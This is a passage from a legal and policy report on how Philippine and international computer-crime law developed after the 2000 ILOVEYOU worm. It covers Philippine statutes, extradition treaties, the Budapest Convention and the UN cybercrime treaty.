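The April version of the bill already punishes "the introduction of computer viruses and the like", and its list of co-authors makes it very unlikely that someone added this wording after the outbreak. According to the Philippine Senate's *Legislative History* (2000), ten senators joined the bill as co-authors on 4 April and three more on 10 April. The printed text of the Philippine Senate's *An Act Providing for an Electronic Commerce Law and for Other Purposes* lists the ten but not the three, so it must be the print that the senators received on 6 April, four weeks before the worm.

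The Senate did not rush the bill either. It spent about eight weeks on it, including five days of questions to the sponsor and several more days of amendments, and passed it 16 to 0 with one abstention. It sent the bill to the House on 11 April.

The hurry began in the House after the outbreak. According to The Philippine Star, the majority leader, Eduardo Gullas, said on 14 May that debate on the House's bill would open within days and that he hoped to pass it before Congress adjourned on 8 June. On 6 June, the Senate asked for a conference to merge its bill, which had 32 sections, with the House's, which had 40. The House approved the merged text on 7 June and the Senate on 8 June, about two days after the Senate's request.

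The hurry changed the hacking clause surprisingly little. The conferees took the Senate's wording on viruses, restored the broader wording about access "in order to corrupt", which the House had kept, and left the penalty as it had been in February. Magsaysay had expected the House to be harsher "in the wake of the Love Bug attack". He had heard of a congressman who wanted to raise the fine to 1 million pesos and the prison term to ten years, but neither figure was included in the clause.

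It is fair to call the last month of the process rushed, but not the offence itself. If anything, the problem with the haste was that nobody rethought the clause after the worm, even though the Senate had written it for a trade bill. Some legislators evidently thought the clause was not enough. On 7 June, the day the House approved the merged text, Representative Ma. Victoria Locsin filed a separate Computer Abuse Act, the Philippine House of Representatives' *An Act Defining Computer Crimes, Providing Penalties Therefor and for Other Purposes* (2000). Magsaysay had also recently filed his own bill on computer fraud.

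The delay that kept the Philippines from punishing de Guzman came in the two years or so between the first work on the subject and the Senate's vote, not in April, when the House sat on the bill. Under full international pressure, the House debate, the conference and the signing together took about a month. If the House had started on 11 April and moved as fast, the law would still have been signed about a week after the outbreak.

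### What the clause left out

Joseph Alehendro, a lawyer whom Cutler interviewed, called the Act "just a prototype" that had not kept up with technology. A survey of 52 countries later that year nevertheless ranked the Philippines among those with the most up-to-date computer-crime laws. Both judgments are understandable, because the clause as written covers most of what a hacker can do, but it is loosely worded and the rest of the Act does little to support it.

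The Act does not define "access" or "interference", although the whole offence depends on them. The Philippine House of Representatives' version, *Electronic Commerce Act of 2000* (2000), defined access as entry to an open system or an electronic document "for any purpose whatsoever", but the conferees dropped the definition. The Act also does not explain what a virus is, or how much "and the like" covers. Philippine courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, so this loose wording may make it harder to convict a defendant with a good lawyer. It may also deter security researchers from testing systems for holes.

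The Act also gives investigators no new powers. It does not require internet providers to keep connection records or hand them over quickly, and it sets no rules for searching a computer. It helps only once the police have evidence, since a judge may no longer reject an email or a log simply because it is electronic. Gullas told The Philippine Star that this would make computer crimes easier to prosecute, and the NBI's case against de Guzman did rest largely on providers' logs.

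The lack of a law may have contributed to the lack of evidence. A Philippine judge may issue a search warrant only in connection with one specific offence, and in the first days after the outbreak the NBI was still looking for one. By the time its agents entered the apartment, the computer was gone. If the law had already contained a suitable offence on 4 May, the agents might have been able to apply for a warrant sooner and might have found more evidence against de Guzman. This is speculation, since they would still have had to trace the right apartment.

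The Act also does not address offences abroad. This might not have mattered in de Guzman's case, because he acted in Manila. But Representative Joker Arroyo argued in May 2000, when only the older laws applied, that the NBI should drop its investigation because "no one has been injured in the Philippines". He was surely wrong about that, but a defence lawyer could have made a similar argument under section 33(a), which does not specify whether damage to computers in other countries counts. Nor does the Act specify whether Philippine courts may try someone abroad who attacks computers in Manila. Section 39 reserves the Act's "statutory rules" for people whose home countries grant Filipinos the same. The drafters were plainly thinking of trade, and the provision fits poorly in a law that also covers worms.

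Section 33(a) carries a maximum of three years in prison, even for someone who destroys files on half a million computers. Under the credit-card law that prosecutors had tried first, a first offender faced six to ten years for using one stolen access device. Nobody involved seems to have explained the difference publicly, but the history of the clause suggests a mundane reason. Senators chose the prison term in February 2000 for a bill about commerce, before the ILOVEYOU worm spread, and no later version changed it. The credit-card law dealt entirely with fraud and set out graduated sentences for it.

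The fines narrow the gap slightly. Under the credit-card law, the fine was 10,000 pesos or twice what the offender gained, and de Guzman gained almost nothing. Under section 33(a), it depends on what the victims lost and has no upper limit. But a former student could not have paid even a small part of the damage, so in practice the prison term was the penalty that mattered.

Section 33(d) of the Act punishes "other violations" with up to six years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million pesos. One such violation is passing on a confidential document obtained under powers the Act confers. An official who did that could therefore face twice the maximum prison term of someone who released a worm. The February draft contained the same catch-all with the same six years, and it looks like an oversight that lawmakers never corrected.

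### Few cases

The Philippines was short of people to enforce a law of this kind. Asked whether the police were ready, Magsaysay told Ocampo that he thought the whole NBI had ten computers and that he had heard seven of them did not work properly. The Act's section on funding pays for government offices to go online but sets aside nothing for investigators. Some years later, DigitalFilipino reported that the NBI and the national police had still received no money for training or equipment in this field and were relying on donations from foreign governments.

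According to the same guide, hacking incidents were increasing, and many owners of hacked websites repaired the damage and told nobody. The guide also mentions the conviction of "the first Filipino hacker" under the Act, which reportedly came in 2005 after a guilty plea to breaking into government websites. If the date is right, it took five years to get one conviction under the clause, and the plea meant that prosecutors did not have to prove their case at a trial.

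Trade secretary Manuel Roxas doubted that the law would deter people like the worm's author. "It is a challenge for them," he said on the day of the signing, according to Knowles. Later complaints that attacks were increasing are consistent with his view, but they are weak evidence for it, because the number of Filipinos online was increasing too. There have also been too few cases to tell how well the clause's wording would hold up in court.

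### The Cybercrime Prevention Act and the Disini ruling

Congress took twelve years to replace the clause with something more complete. There was no shortage of proposals. The Philippine Senate committee report on the bill that finally succeeded lists 15 earlier Senate bills that it replaced. The result, Republic Act 10175 or the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, splits the single offence of hacking into several, and the split follows the worm's four acts rather closely:

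- *Illegal access* means entering any part of a computer system without right. It requires no damage.
- *Data interference* means altering, damaging or deleting data without right, "including the introduction or transmission of viruses". It can be intentional or reckless.
- *System interference* means hindering the working of a computer or a network, which is what happened to the mail servers.
- *Misuse of devices* covers making or distributing a program designed mainly for committing such offences, and also covers dealing in passwords for that purpose.

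The word "reckless" closes a gap that de Guzman's lawyer had hinted at in 2000, because a person who writes a worm and lets it escape through gross carelessness can now be guilty of data interference. The misuse offence lets police act before a password stealer has worked, and the Act also punishes attempts. Most of these crimes now carry six to twelve years in prison, a fine, or both, so the minimum prison term is twice the old maximum.

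The 2012 Act also adds most of what the 2000 Act left out. Providers must preserve traffic data for at least six months. With a court warrant, the police can make them disclose it and can search and seize computers. Tech Wire Asia's *Philippine Senate Approves Cybercrime Prevention Act* described these powers while the bill was still in Congress. Philippine courts may try Filipinos for these offences wherever they commit them. The courts may also try anyone who uses a computer in the Philippines to commit them, or who harms a person who was in the country at the time.

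The Supreme Court suspended the Cybercrime Prevention Act on 9 October 2012, six days after it took effect. The Act faced many petitions, mostly about free speech. Journalists, lawyers and legislators objected that it punished online libel more heavily than libel in print and let the Justice Department block online material without a court order. The suspension, at first for 120 days and then indefinitely, covered the whole Act, including the parts on hacking that few people objected to. In the meantime, section 33(a) of the E-Commerce Act was again the main law used against hackers.

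The court ruled in February 2014, in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice*. It struck down the power to block material, the power to collect traffic data in real time without a warrant, and a ban on unsolicited advertising. It upheld online libel, but only for the original author of a post, and it upheld the offences that matter here. The petitioners had argued that the data interference offence was so broad that it would discourage legitimate speech. The court answered that the provision punished a kind of vandalism, the wilful destruction of other people's data, which no constitutional freedom protects. In 2000 the nearest offence to vandalism in Philippine law had been malicious mischief, which carried a maximum sentence of six months.

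It took the Philippines almost fourteen years after the worm to get a full set of computer offences, and the powers to investigate them, securely in force. For much of the last two of those years, the obstacle was a dispute about libel. A legislature that ties a widely accepted ban to a controversial one risks losing both, at least for a while.

### Hacking enters the credit-card law

In 2018 the Philippines joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime. A year later Congress amended Republic Act 8484, the law under which the NBI had first charged Ramones and then de Guzman. *Republic Act No. 11449*, which President Rodrigo Duterte approved on 28 August 2019, adds hacking to the acts that count as access device fraud. Its definition of hacking copies section 33(a) of the E-Commerce Act almost word for word, including the reference to viruses "and the like". In May 2000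 Bautista had found nothing about hacking in Republic Act 8484, "either expressly or impliedly".

Congress made this change with banking in mind, not the Love Bug. BusinessMirror's *House okays measure declaring credit card fraud as heinous crime* describes the House version, which passed by 224 votes to none, as an attempt to strengthen trust in electronic banking. The new provisions deal mostly with card skimming and stolen bank details, but the hacking paragraph is not limited to banks, so it would cover a worm on anybody's computer.

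The penalties are now much heavier. Hacking under the amended law carries six to ten years for a first offence, with a fine of at least 500,000 pesos. If it involves "the hacking of a bank's system", it counts as economic sabotage, and the penalty is life imprisonment. De Guzman was never tried, but a student who released a similar worm today could in theory go to prison for life if it got into one bank's computers.

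The amendment also kept the old definition's faults. "Access", "interference" and "and the like" are still undefined, as they were in 2000, and it is still unclear whether hacking that doesn't damage data counts. That question can now decide whether someone goes to prison for at least six years. The amendment also forbids making or possessing malware, but only malware for "the foregoing acts", which don't include hacking because it is listed two paragraphs later. The ban therefore covers a program for stealing card numbers but not one that only spreads and deletes files, for which a prosecutor would have to use the 2012 Act.

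## Why could no other country put him on trial?

Several of the countries the worm hit had laws against what it did, but de Guzman was in Manila, and no country seems to have formally requested his extradition. The United States came closest, since it had a suitable criminal law, an extradition treaty with the Philippines and FBI agents already on the case.

### The American charge

The main American law on computer crime is section 1030 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (1997). In May 2000 its paragraph (a)(5)(A) applied to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization, to a protected computer". A first offence carried up to five years in prison.

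A protected computer was any machine "used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication", which included nearly every computer on the internet, and government computers also counted. Damage meant impairing the "integrity or availability" of data or systems. It usually had to cause a loss of at least $5,000, according to *The Patriot Act*, a summary of how the law changed in 2001. The Love Bug easily exceeded that amount, since the Department of Labor alone had spent more than 2,800 hours on recovery.

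Overwriting a photograph impairs its integrity, and swamping a mail server makes it unavailable. Self-copying was not itself an offence, but the Love Bug also altered the Windows settings of each machine it ran on, which a prosecutor could call an impairment. Stealing passwords fell under a separate paragraph, on obtaining information from a protected computer without authorization, which normally carried a maximum of one year in prison. The maximum rose to five years if the offender acted for financial gain, if the theft furthered another crime or a civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than a set sum.

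Intent would have been the hardest element to prove, as it was in Manila. Paragraph (a)(5)(A) did not cover an accidental release. If de Guzman released the worm on purpose, a prosecutor could argue that he intended it to overwrite files because he had programmed it to do so. His lawyer might have replied that he never intended thousands of dollars of losses. Congress did not make clear until 2001 that an offender need not intend any particular amount of damage. Prosecutors could also have fallen back on paragraph (a)(5)(B), which carried the same five years for someone who deliberately broke into a computer and recklessly damaged it.

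American courts could claim jurisdiction because the damage occurred in the United States. According to the American negotiators' analysis of the extradition treaty, published in *Extradition Treaty with the Philippines* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1996), American courts may hear a case about acts abroad if the crime "was intended to, or did, have effects in this country". A federal court in Connecticut applied this rule to hacking in December 2001, in *United States v. Ivanov*. Ivanov had been in Russia, using a computer there, throughout the alleged conduct. The court held that it could try him because the harm was in the United States, and also because Congress had meant the laws he was charged under to apply abroad. Case law on this point is sparse, according to the National Law Review, and the ruling came a year and a half after the worm. Still, de Guzman's position was much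 like Ivanov's, and an American judge would probably have accepted the case.

But federal courts do not start a criminal trial without the defendant, so the United States first had to get de Guzman out of the Philippines.

### What the extradition treaty required

The two governments signed the *Philippines and United States of America Extradition Treaty* in Manila in November 1994, and it took effect two years later. It removed several of the usual obstacles to a request:

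- Many countries refuse to hand over their own citizens, but article 6 rules out citizenship as a reason for refusal.
- Article 4 bars extradition after an acquittal or a conviction for the same offence, but not after prosecutors have dropped a case. The negotiators had in mind cases where one country lacks evidence that the other has. The dismissal of August 2000 was therefore no bar.
- Article 2(3) makes it irrelevant whether the two countries call the offence by the same name or put it in the same category.

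Arnold & Porter's *International Extradition* (2020) explains that older treaties listed extraditable crimes by name, while modern ones generally look at the conduct. The Philippine treaty is a modern one. Its negotiators gave the example of mail fraud, an American offence with no exact Philippine counterpart, which Philippine authorities were to treat as ordinary fraud. A Philippine judge would therefore have asked whether any Philippine law punished what de Guzman had done, not whether one specifically banned damaging "protected computers".

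The treaty also sets a minimum for the penalty. Under article 2(1), both countries must punish the offence with *more than one year* in prison. Accounts of the case rarely mention this threshold, but it matters a good deal for the worm's four acts:

| Act | Nearest Philippine offence in May 2000 | Maximum prison term | Enough for extradition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | None | None | No |
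| Destroying files | Malicious mischief | 6 months | Not on its own |
| Overloading mail systems | None that clearly fits | None | No |
| Taking passwords | Fraud with access devices, or theft | 10 years for access devices; for theft, it depends on the value | Possibly |

Even if a Philippine judge had agreed that overwriting files was malicious mischief, the offence would have carried only six months in prison, half the minimum required by the extradition treaty. The Philippines therefore could not have extradited him to the United States for property damage, although American law covered the overwriting of files better than anything else the worm did.

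The remaining possible ground for extradition was the theft of passwords. On paper, the Philippine credit-card law and the law against theft of more than a small sum both carried long enough sentences. An attempted theft would have been enough, because article 2(2) covers attempts. But the American half of the test was uncertain, because prosecutors would have had to prove one of the three circumstances that raised the maximum sentence above one year. Financial gain and high value were both hard to show, since de Guzman says he wanted passwords that worked locally, and an American user's password was of little use to him. Prosecutors might have done better to argue that the theft furthered another offence, such as the damage to files, although the worm destroyed files whether or not it obtained a password. Computer fraud was also a difficult charge, because the law made an exception for people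 who obtained only computer time worth up to $5,000 a year, and free internet access fits that description fairly well.

The Philippine half depended on a reading of the credit-card law that Bautista had rejected in his memorandum. Article 17 obliges the country that receives a request to represent the other country in court. So lawyers from the Philippine Justice Department would have had to persuade a judge that the credit-card law covered hacking, although the department had decided that it did not. They would also have needed enough evidence to justify a trial under Philippine law, and in August the department found the NBI's evidence of theft insufficient.

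If the password charge had somehow justified extradition, the United States could also have tried de Guzman for destroying files, provided that malicious mischief covered it. Under article 2(5), a country that extradites someone for one serious offence must also do so for lesser ones, as long as they are crimes in both countries. The United States still could not have tried him for the self-copying or the flood of email, because article 13 generally limits a trial to the offences for which the other country agreed to extradite.

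### Where did the crime happen?

Matching offences might not have been enough to require extradition. Under Article 2(4), if an offence was committed outside the requesting country, that country can insist on extradition only if the other country would punish an offence committed abroad "in similar circumstances". De Guzman had sent the worm from Manila, so his lawyer could have argued that this rule applied. American lawyers would have answered that the damage was part of the offence and had happened in the United States. The negotiators' analysis partly supports this answer, since it describes the rule as dealing with acts "wholly outside" American territory.

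If a Philippine court had sided with de Guzman, the extradition request would have been at risk. The Revised Penal Code applied abroad only in a few situations, such as crimes on Philippine ships, forgery of Philippine money, treason and piracy. The treaty's negotiators expected difficulty even in extraditing drug traffickers who had acted outside the United States. In such cases the Philippine justice minister may still send the request to the courts, but does not have to. The Senate committee thought the treaty's phrase "in similar circumstances" was vague enough to give a reluctant government "wiggle room".

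### Evidence without a crime

On the day they signed the extradition treaty, the two governments also signed a *Treaty on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters*. It has no dual criminality rule, so under article 1 each country must help the other "without regard to whether the conduct" is an offence under its own law. In a letter that the U.S. Senate (1995) printed in *Treaty with the Philippines on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters*, the State Department explained that American and Philippine criminal law differed a good deal, and that a dual criminality rule would have limited the areas in which the two countries could help each other.

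This meant American prosecutors could ask Manila to obtain Sky Internet's logs in a form an American court would accept, and to compel witnesses to answer questions, even if no Philippine law had been broken. Searches were less certain because Article 14 requires the request to contain whatever would justify a search under local law, so the lack of a specific Philippine offence might again have been an obstacle.

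The treaty provided no way to send de Guzman abroad for trial. It lets one country invite a person to testify there, and it allows a prisoner to be transferred for a case abroad, but only if the prisoner agrees. The FBI could in principle have used the treaty to put together a complete file against him, but the United States would still not have had him there to stand trial.

### The FBI's plans

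American officials were considering extradition within days of the outbreak. They told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that a request would be the first extradition attempt for a computer crime. After Bautista's memorandum became public, Pinsent Masons still thought it "perhaps possible" that the United States or Britain could have a suspect extradited. Nothing more seems to have happened until May 2003, when Ricardo Diaz of the NBI told The Philippine Star that the last time he had conferred with the FBI, "they were in the process of filing charges". He said the Americans wanted to make an example of de Guzman, and that the NBI would gladly help if an American court issued a warrant.

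Article 7 requires every request to hand over someone for trial to include copies of the warrant and the charging document. UNAFEI's *Resource Material Series No. 57*, from a United Nations training institute for criminal justice officials, describes how the Philippine foreign secretary checks for such papers before a request goes any further. So the United States had to charge de Guzman in its own courts before it could request his extradition.

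No American indictment of de Guzman has come to light. This doesn't quite prove there was none, because a grand jury can indict someone in secret, and Diaz was only passing on what FBI agents had told him. But there is good evidence that no extradition request followed in the months after his remark. The U.S. Embassy in Manila's *U.S.-RP extradition treaty benefits both countries*, published in November 2003, lists every request under the treaty since 1997. The United States had made 23, for murder, fraud, sexual assault, drugs and, in one case, the illegal export of coral, but none for computer crime. The general time limit for federal crimes is five years, so an indictment after May 2005 would normally have come too late.

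Diaz accepted that the E-Commerce Act was not retroactive, yet he still talked about extradition as a real prospect. One argument would reconcile these positions. The treaty covers an offence that "is punishable" in both countries and doesn't specify when it must be punishable. By 2003 the Philippines punished the release of a virus with up to three years in prison, well above the treaty's minimum. De Guzman's act was already a crime in the United States when he committed it, and an American court would have applied American law, so it would not have punished him under a law made afterwards. The Senate committee used similar reasoning to defend article 19, which applies the treaty to crimes older than the treaty.

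The objection is that the E-Commerce Act never made de Guzman's own act punishable in the Philippines, only later acts of the same kind. This seems the more natural reading of "punishable under the laws in both Contracting Parties", and a Philippine court that took the ban on ex post facto laws seriously would probably have preferred it, but no court ruled on it. Worms released after June 2000 did not raise this problem. Because the treaty defines extraditable offences by conduct, it covers new offences as soon as both countries have them, so the Philippines could extradite the author of a later worm without amending the treaty.

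Even a sound extradition request might have taken years. All nine people whom the Philippines had handed over by November 2003 had waived their right to fight extradition in court. Diaz cited Mark Jimenez, a Manila congressman, as a success. Jimenez appears to be the person on the embassy's list whom the United States had sought since 1999 for campaign fraud and tax evasion, and who went in December 2002 after waiving his right to a hearing. De Guzman had little reason to go voluntarily, and his lawyer had already successfully opposed the NBI.

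### Safe at home

Other countries would have faced the same problem. Canada's extradition treaty with the Philippines also requires that both countries punish the act with a maximum sentence of at least a year (Government of Canada, 1990). Even with an adequate computer-crime law in Canada, a prosecutor there would have needed a matching Philippine offence, which did not exist.

None of this would have protected de Guzman abroad. Ivanov's case reached an American court because FBI agents had lured him to Seattle with a fake job interview. De Guzman had job offers from abroad too, but in 2003 the NBI's computer crime division told The Philippine Star that he had never had a passport or left the country. While he stayed in the Philippines, the missing offence in Philippine law kept other countries from using their own laws against him, at least for the destroyed files and the flood of email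 that had done most of the damage.

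## How common were such gaps, and what did closing them achieve?

In 2000, many countries had computer-crime laws as limited as the Philippines'. The best-known count comes from *Cyber Crime . . . and Punishment?* (December 2000), a survey of 52 countries that McConnell International, a Washington consulting firm, carried out after prosecutors dropped the charges against de Guzman. Newspapers reported the survey widely, but some of its entries are plainly wrong.

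### The survey of 52 countries

The firm asked governments which laws they would use to prosecute crimes against public and private computers. It then checked whether each country had updated its statutes to cover ten types of crime: intercepting, modifying and stealing data, interfering with networks and sabotaging them, unauthorized access, spreading viruses, computer forgery, computer fraud, and helping others commit such crimes.

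| Types of crime in updated laws | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | France, Italy, New Zealand, Nigeria, Vietnam |
| One to five | 9 | Brazil, China, Spain, United Kingdom |
| Six or more | 10 | Australia, India, Japan, Philippines, United States |

(Some newspapers had the last two figures the other way round. The Irish Times' *UN survey finds cyber crime slips through legal net* gives ten countries with partial laws and nine with broader ones, and Strope (2000), in *Most nations behind curve on cybercrime laws*, also has nine. The firm's own country-by-country table supports the figures above.)

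Only the Philippines covered all ten types. The United States and Japan each covered nine. The type most relevant to a case like the Love Bug is spreading viruses, which is ticked in the table for only eight of the 52 countries: Canada, China, Estonia, India, Mauritius, the Philippines, Turkey and the United States.

Britain has no tick in that column, although a British court had already convicted a man of spreading viruses. France and Italy are listed as having no updated laws, but France had punished unauthorized access to computer systems since 1988, and Italy had created a set of computer offences in 1993. These are large countries with well-known statutes, so the errors raise doubts about the entries for smaller countries, whose laws are harder to check.

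How the firm collected its answers probably explains some of this. It sent its questions to a UN-sponsored network it ran for government officials who worked on internet policy. Such officials are not prosecutors and might not know the penal code well. Some governments sent statutes, some sent draft laws, and some only said they had no plans, and the firm graded what it received. But it let countries comment on a draft of the results, so France and Italy apparently had a chance to object.

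Another problem is that the survey counted updated statutes, and a country with an old but flexible law may not need an update. The firm recognised this for Canada, where it counted computer fraud as covered because prosecutors had already won such cases, but it does not seem to have treated every country the same way. In most of the 33 countries, nobody had tested the old laws in court, so it was unclear whether those laws left a gap.

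Other entries overstate what the laws covered. In some countries with a tick for unauthorized access, it was a crime only if the intruder meant harm. In others, taking data was a crime only if the data concerned a person's religion or health. Many laws protected only government computers. Australia has seven ticks, but one of its political parties had complained that September that South Australia was becoming a haven for computer criminals because it had not updated its laws.

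McConnell International also sold advice to governments on such matters, and an alliance of technology industry associations supported the survey, so both had some interest in a worrying result. But the countries' own replies support the basic finding. New Zealand, a rich country with a good legal system, told the firm that it had no general computer-crime offences. Sudan was planning a workshop on the subject, Vietnam was still gathering information, and Gambia hoped that an international organisation would draft a law it could copy. Thirteen of the 33 countries reported work of this kind, which they probably wouldn't have started if they had thought their existing law was enough.

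So 33 is an unreliable count of the countries where the worm's author would have gone free, and the true number may have been lower. But offence gaps were common enough that a worm could easily have come from another country with one.

### The Philippines' ten ticks

The Philippines got its perfect score six months after passing the E-Commerce Act. The Act's single clause on hacking does not mention forgery, fraud or helping another hacker, so the ticks for those crimes must be based on a generous reading of the clause or on older laws.

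The survey was also limited to offences. The Council of Europe, which then had 41 member states, was drafting a convention that also covered investigators' powers, attempts and offences committed abroad. The Act fell well short of that convention because it left out all three.

The score doesn't measure enforcement either, and the NBI had hardly any working computers. The firm listed the Philippines, where the maximum prison term was three years, among the countries with stronger penalties, so penalties elsewhere must have been light.

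### How the Budapest Convention closes a gap

McConnell International recommended that countries agree on a common model, so that dual criminality requirements would no longer block extradition. It had the Council of Europe's draft in mind. The Council adopted the final text, the Convention on Cybercrime (or Budapest Convention), in November 2001, and it took effect on 1 July 2004, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*.

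The Convention works mainly through three duties.

1. *Common offences.* Each party must make a list of acts criminal in its own law. The list includes illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data, interference with systems, the misuse of devices such as hacking tools and passwords, and computer forgery and fraud. This closes the offence gap at home. It also removes the dual criminality obstacle for other parties, because an act on the list should be a crime in all of them.
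2. *Extradition or prosecution.* The listed offences automatically count as extraditable under existing treaties between parties. If a country refuses to hand over a suspect only because he is its citizen, or because it thinks the case belongs in its own courts, it must put the case before its own prosecutors when the other country asks.
3. *Assistance.* Parties must help each other gather electronic evidence. A party can ask another to preserve data at once, before the formal request for the data is ready, and every party must have a contact point that answers day and night.

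If the Convention and the laws it requires had applied in the Philippines in May 2000, overwriting files and swamping mail servers would have been crimes there as well as in the United States. American investigators could have asked Philippine authorities within hours to preserve Sky Internet's logs. De Guzman's family might still have removed the computer from the apartment, but the NBI could have named an offence when applying for a search warrant.

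The Convention leaves some gaps open. It applies only to intentional acts, so it does little to close the person gap. It requires extradition only if both countries punish the offence with a maximum of at least one year in prison, but it doesn't specify how long their sentences must be. A party could set a maximum of six months, as the Philippines did for malicious mischief, and would then have no duty to extradite. The Convention also allows reservations, so a party may, for example, choose to punish interference with data only when serious harm results.

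Industry groups had complained about the cost of helping investigators under the draft, and feared that a ban on hacking tools would catch people who test systems for weaknesses. Privacy groups thought the draft lacked safeguards for individual rights. The final text addresses the concern about testing fairly directly, by exempting tools for authorised testing. It does less to address the privacy groups' concern, because each party must provide adequate protection for human rights but largely decides for itself what that means.

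On 2 June 2026 the Convention had 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Two more states had signed but not ratified it, and 13 had been invited to join. Fourteen countries joined between December 2023 and May 2026, most of them in Africa and the Pacific. A newer protocol on electronic evidence has only four parties, one fewer than it needs to take effect, and 48 signatories that have yet to ratify it.

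At least 15 of the 33 countries that McConnell International listed without updated laws now belong to the Convention, including France, Italy, Norway, Iceland, and New Zealand, which joined only in August 2025. That doesn't prove the Convention caused them to change their laws. France and Italy already had computer crime laws, and others might have passed them anyway as more of their citizens went online.

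The Philippines asked to join the Budapest Convention in 2007, when the clause in the E-Commerce Act was still its only hacking law. It acceded in March 2018, when the Cybercrime Prevention Act was in force. A country outside Europe also needs an invitation, which the existing parties must approve. Invitations now expire, and Trinidad and Tobago's was valid only until October 2026.

China, India and Russia have not joined the Convention. China and India, which did not help write it, would need an invitation. Russia, a member of the Council of Europe from 1996 to 2022, could have signed without one. Its main objection was to article 32(b), which lets investigators in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with the legal authority to disclose the data consents. A suspect in any of these three countries is as hard for the Convention's members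 to reach as de Guzman was for the Americans, unless another treaty applies.

### A second treaty, with three ratifications

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, proposed by Russia, is open to every state. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) describes almost five years of negotiations among more than 150 countries. The General Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

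It works much like the Budapest Convention. Parties must criminalize hacking, malware and attacks on computer systems, preserve data for each other and maintain a round-the-clock network of contacts. They must also outlaw some acts that computers merely make easier, such as online fraud and sharing intimate images without consent.

By November 2026, the UN cybercrime convention had 95 signatories and three ratifications, according to Diario Libre. The lists in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* give the same total, which includes the European Union and Palestine. Thirteen countries signed in one week that September, including India, Indonesia, Norway and the Netherlands. China, Russia and the Philippines had already signed in Hanoi.

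The United States had not signed by the end of September 2026, according to the Dutch government's record of signatures. At the time of the ceremony, a State Department spokesperson told The Record, a computer security news site, that the country "continues to review the treaty".

Signing the treaty does not oblige a country to change its criminal law. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Shortly after the Hanoi ceremony, the Global Initiative, which researches organised crime, wrote that reaching 40 ratifications "should not take long". A year later, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, all between February and April 2026.

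More ratifications were on the way, but the treaty was still far from taking effect. Nicaragua's parliament approved it unanimously in early December 2026, according to ABC Color's *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU* (2026), though the approval counts towards the 40 only once Nicaragua deposits it at the UN. Russia's government planned to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of the year, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

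The first three ratifications also show how a country can join such a treaty and keep some of its gaps:

- Azerbaijan will punish interference with data only if it causes serious harm, and illegal access only if the intruder breaks through security measures with a dishonest or criminal purpose. Suppose that someone in Baku releases a worm that alters a few settings on each machine and does nothing else. That might be a crime in the countries it reaches and not in Azerbaijan, and dual criminality would then block extradition.
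- Vietnam will treat the treaty as a legal basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. Azerbaijan has declared that it will, so the two could use it between themselves. A country that makes no such declaration would need a separate agreement with Vietnam.
- Qatar rejects three articles, which deal with sexual material and not with attacks on computers, so its reservation would make no difference in a case like the Love Bug.

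All three also refuse to let other parties take disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice. If one of them failed to pass the laws the treaty requires, the other parties could complain but not sue.

Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Kazakhstan, Nicaragua, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, which McConnell International listed as lacking updated laws, remain outside the Budapest Convention but have signed the UN treaty. Others on the list, including Ethiopia, Lebanon and Zambia, belong to neither treaty, though a country can have a computer-crime law without belonging to either.

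### The human-rights objections

The human-rights dispute over the UN treaty is mainly about evidence. The treaty lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which it defines as an offence with a maximum prison term of four years or more, even if the crime didn't involve an attack on a computer. Online libel in the Philippines carries a maximum above four years, so the Philippine government could use the treaty to ask another country for the emails of a journalist it wanted to prosecute for an article. The same rule would apply to criticism of the government or gay relationships in countries that punish them with long sentences.

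Supporters reply that the powers come with safeguards. According to Diario Libre, investigative measures must have oversight, clear limits and effective remedies, and states must respect their obligations under international human-rights law. The treaty also lets a country refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good reason to believe the request is meant to punish someone for political opinions.

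The refusal clauses protect people only when the country holding the data wants to use them, so they don't help a dissident whose emails are in a country friendly to the government pursuing him. This protection also conflicts somewhat with the aim of closing gaps, because dual criminality protects the journalist but also protected de Guzman. A treaty limited to a short list of computer crimes can weaken dual criminality for those crimes with little effect on journalists. That is much harder for a treaty that covers every serious crime.

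Governments also failed, at a meeting in January 2026, to settle the rules for the conference of member states that will review how the treaty works, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). They mainly disagreed about how long outside organisations' accreditation should last, when those organisations may speak, and whether anyone may refer to the situation in a particular country. If such references are barred, a rights group could attend the conference but could not tell it which government was misusing the treaty.

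Governments have also left room for a supplementary protocol, which could add more offences to the treaty. Russia originally wanted the treaty to cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza, but the other negotiators did not accept this.

### Do matching laws reduce attacks?

Counting laws and treaties does little to show whether they made anyone safer. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) examines whether the Budapest Convention reduced distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a server with traffic until it can no longer serve its real users.

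The data cover 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They include only attacks in which the attackers put random false return addresses on their traffic. A server under attack sends replies to those addresses, and researchers who monitor unused parts of the internet can pick up some of the replies. The data therefore show where the victims were, but not where the attackers were.

During those years 23 of the 106 countries began to enforce the Convention. The researchers tested whether the daily number of attacked addresses per internet host (roughly, per connected computer) fell in each country once the Convention applied there. They allowed for fixed differences between countries, days on which attacks rose or fell everywhere, and steady trends within each country. They also allowed for factors such as national income, the quality of government and the number of computer-crime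 laws the country had passed on its own.

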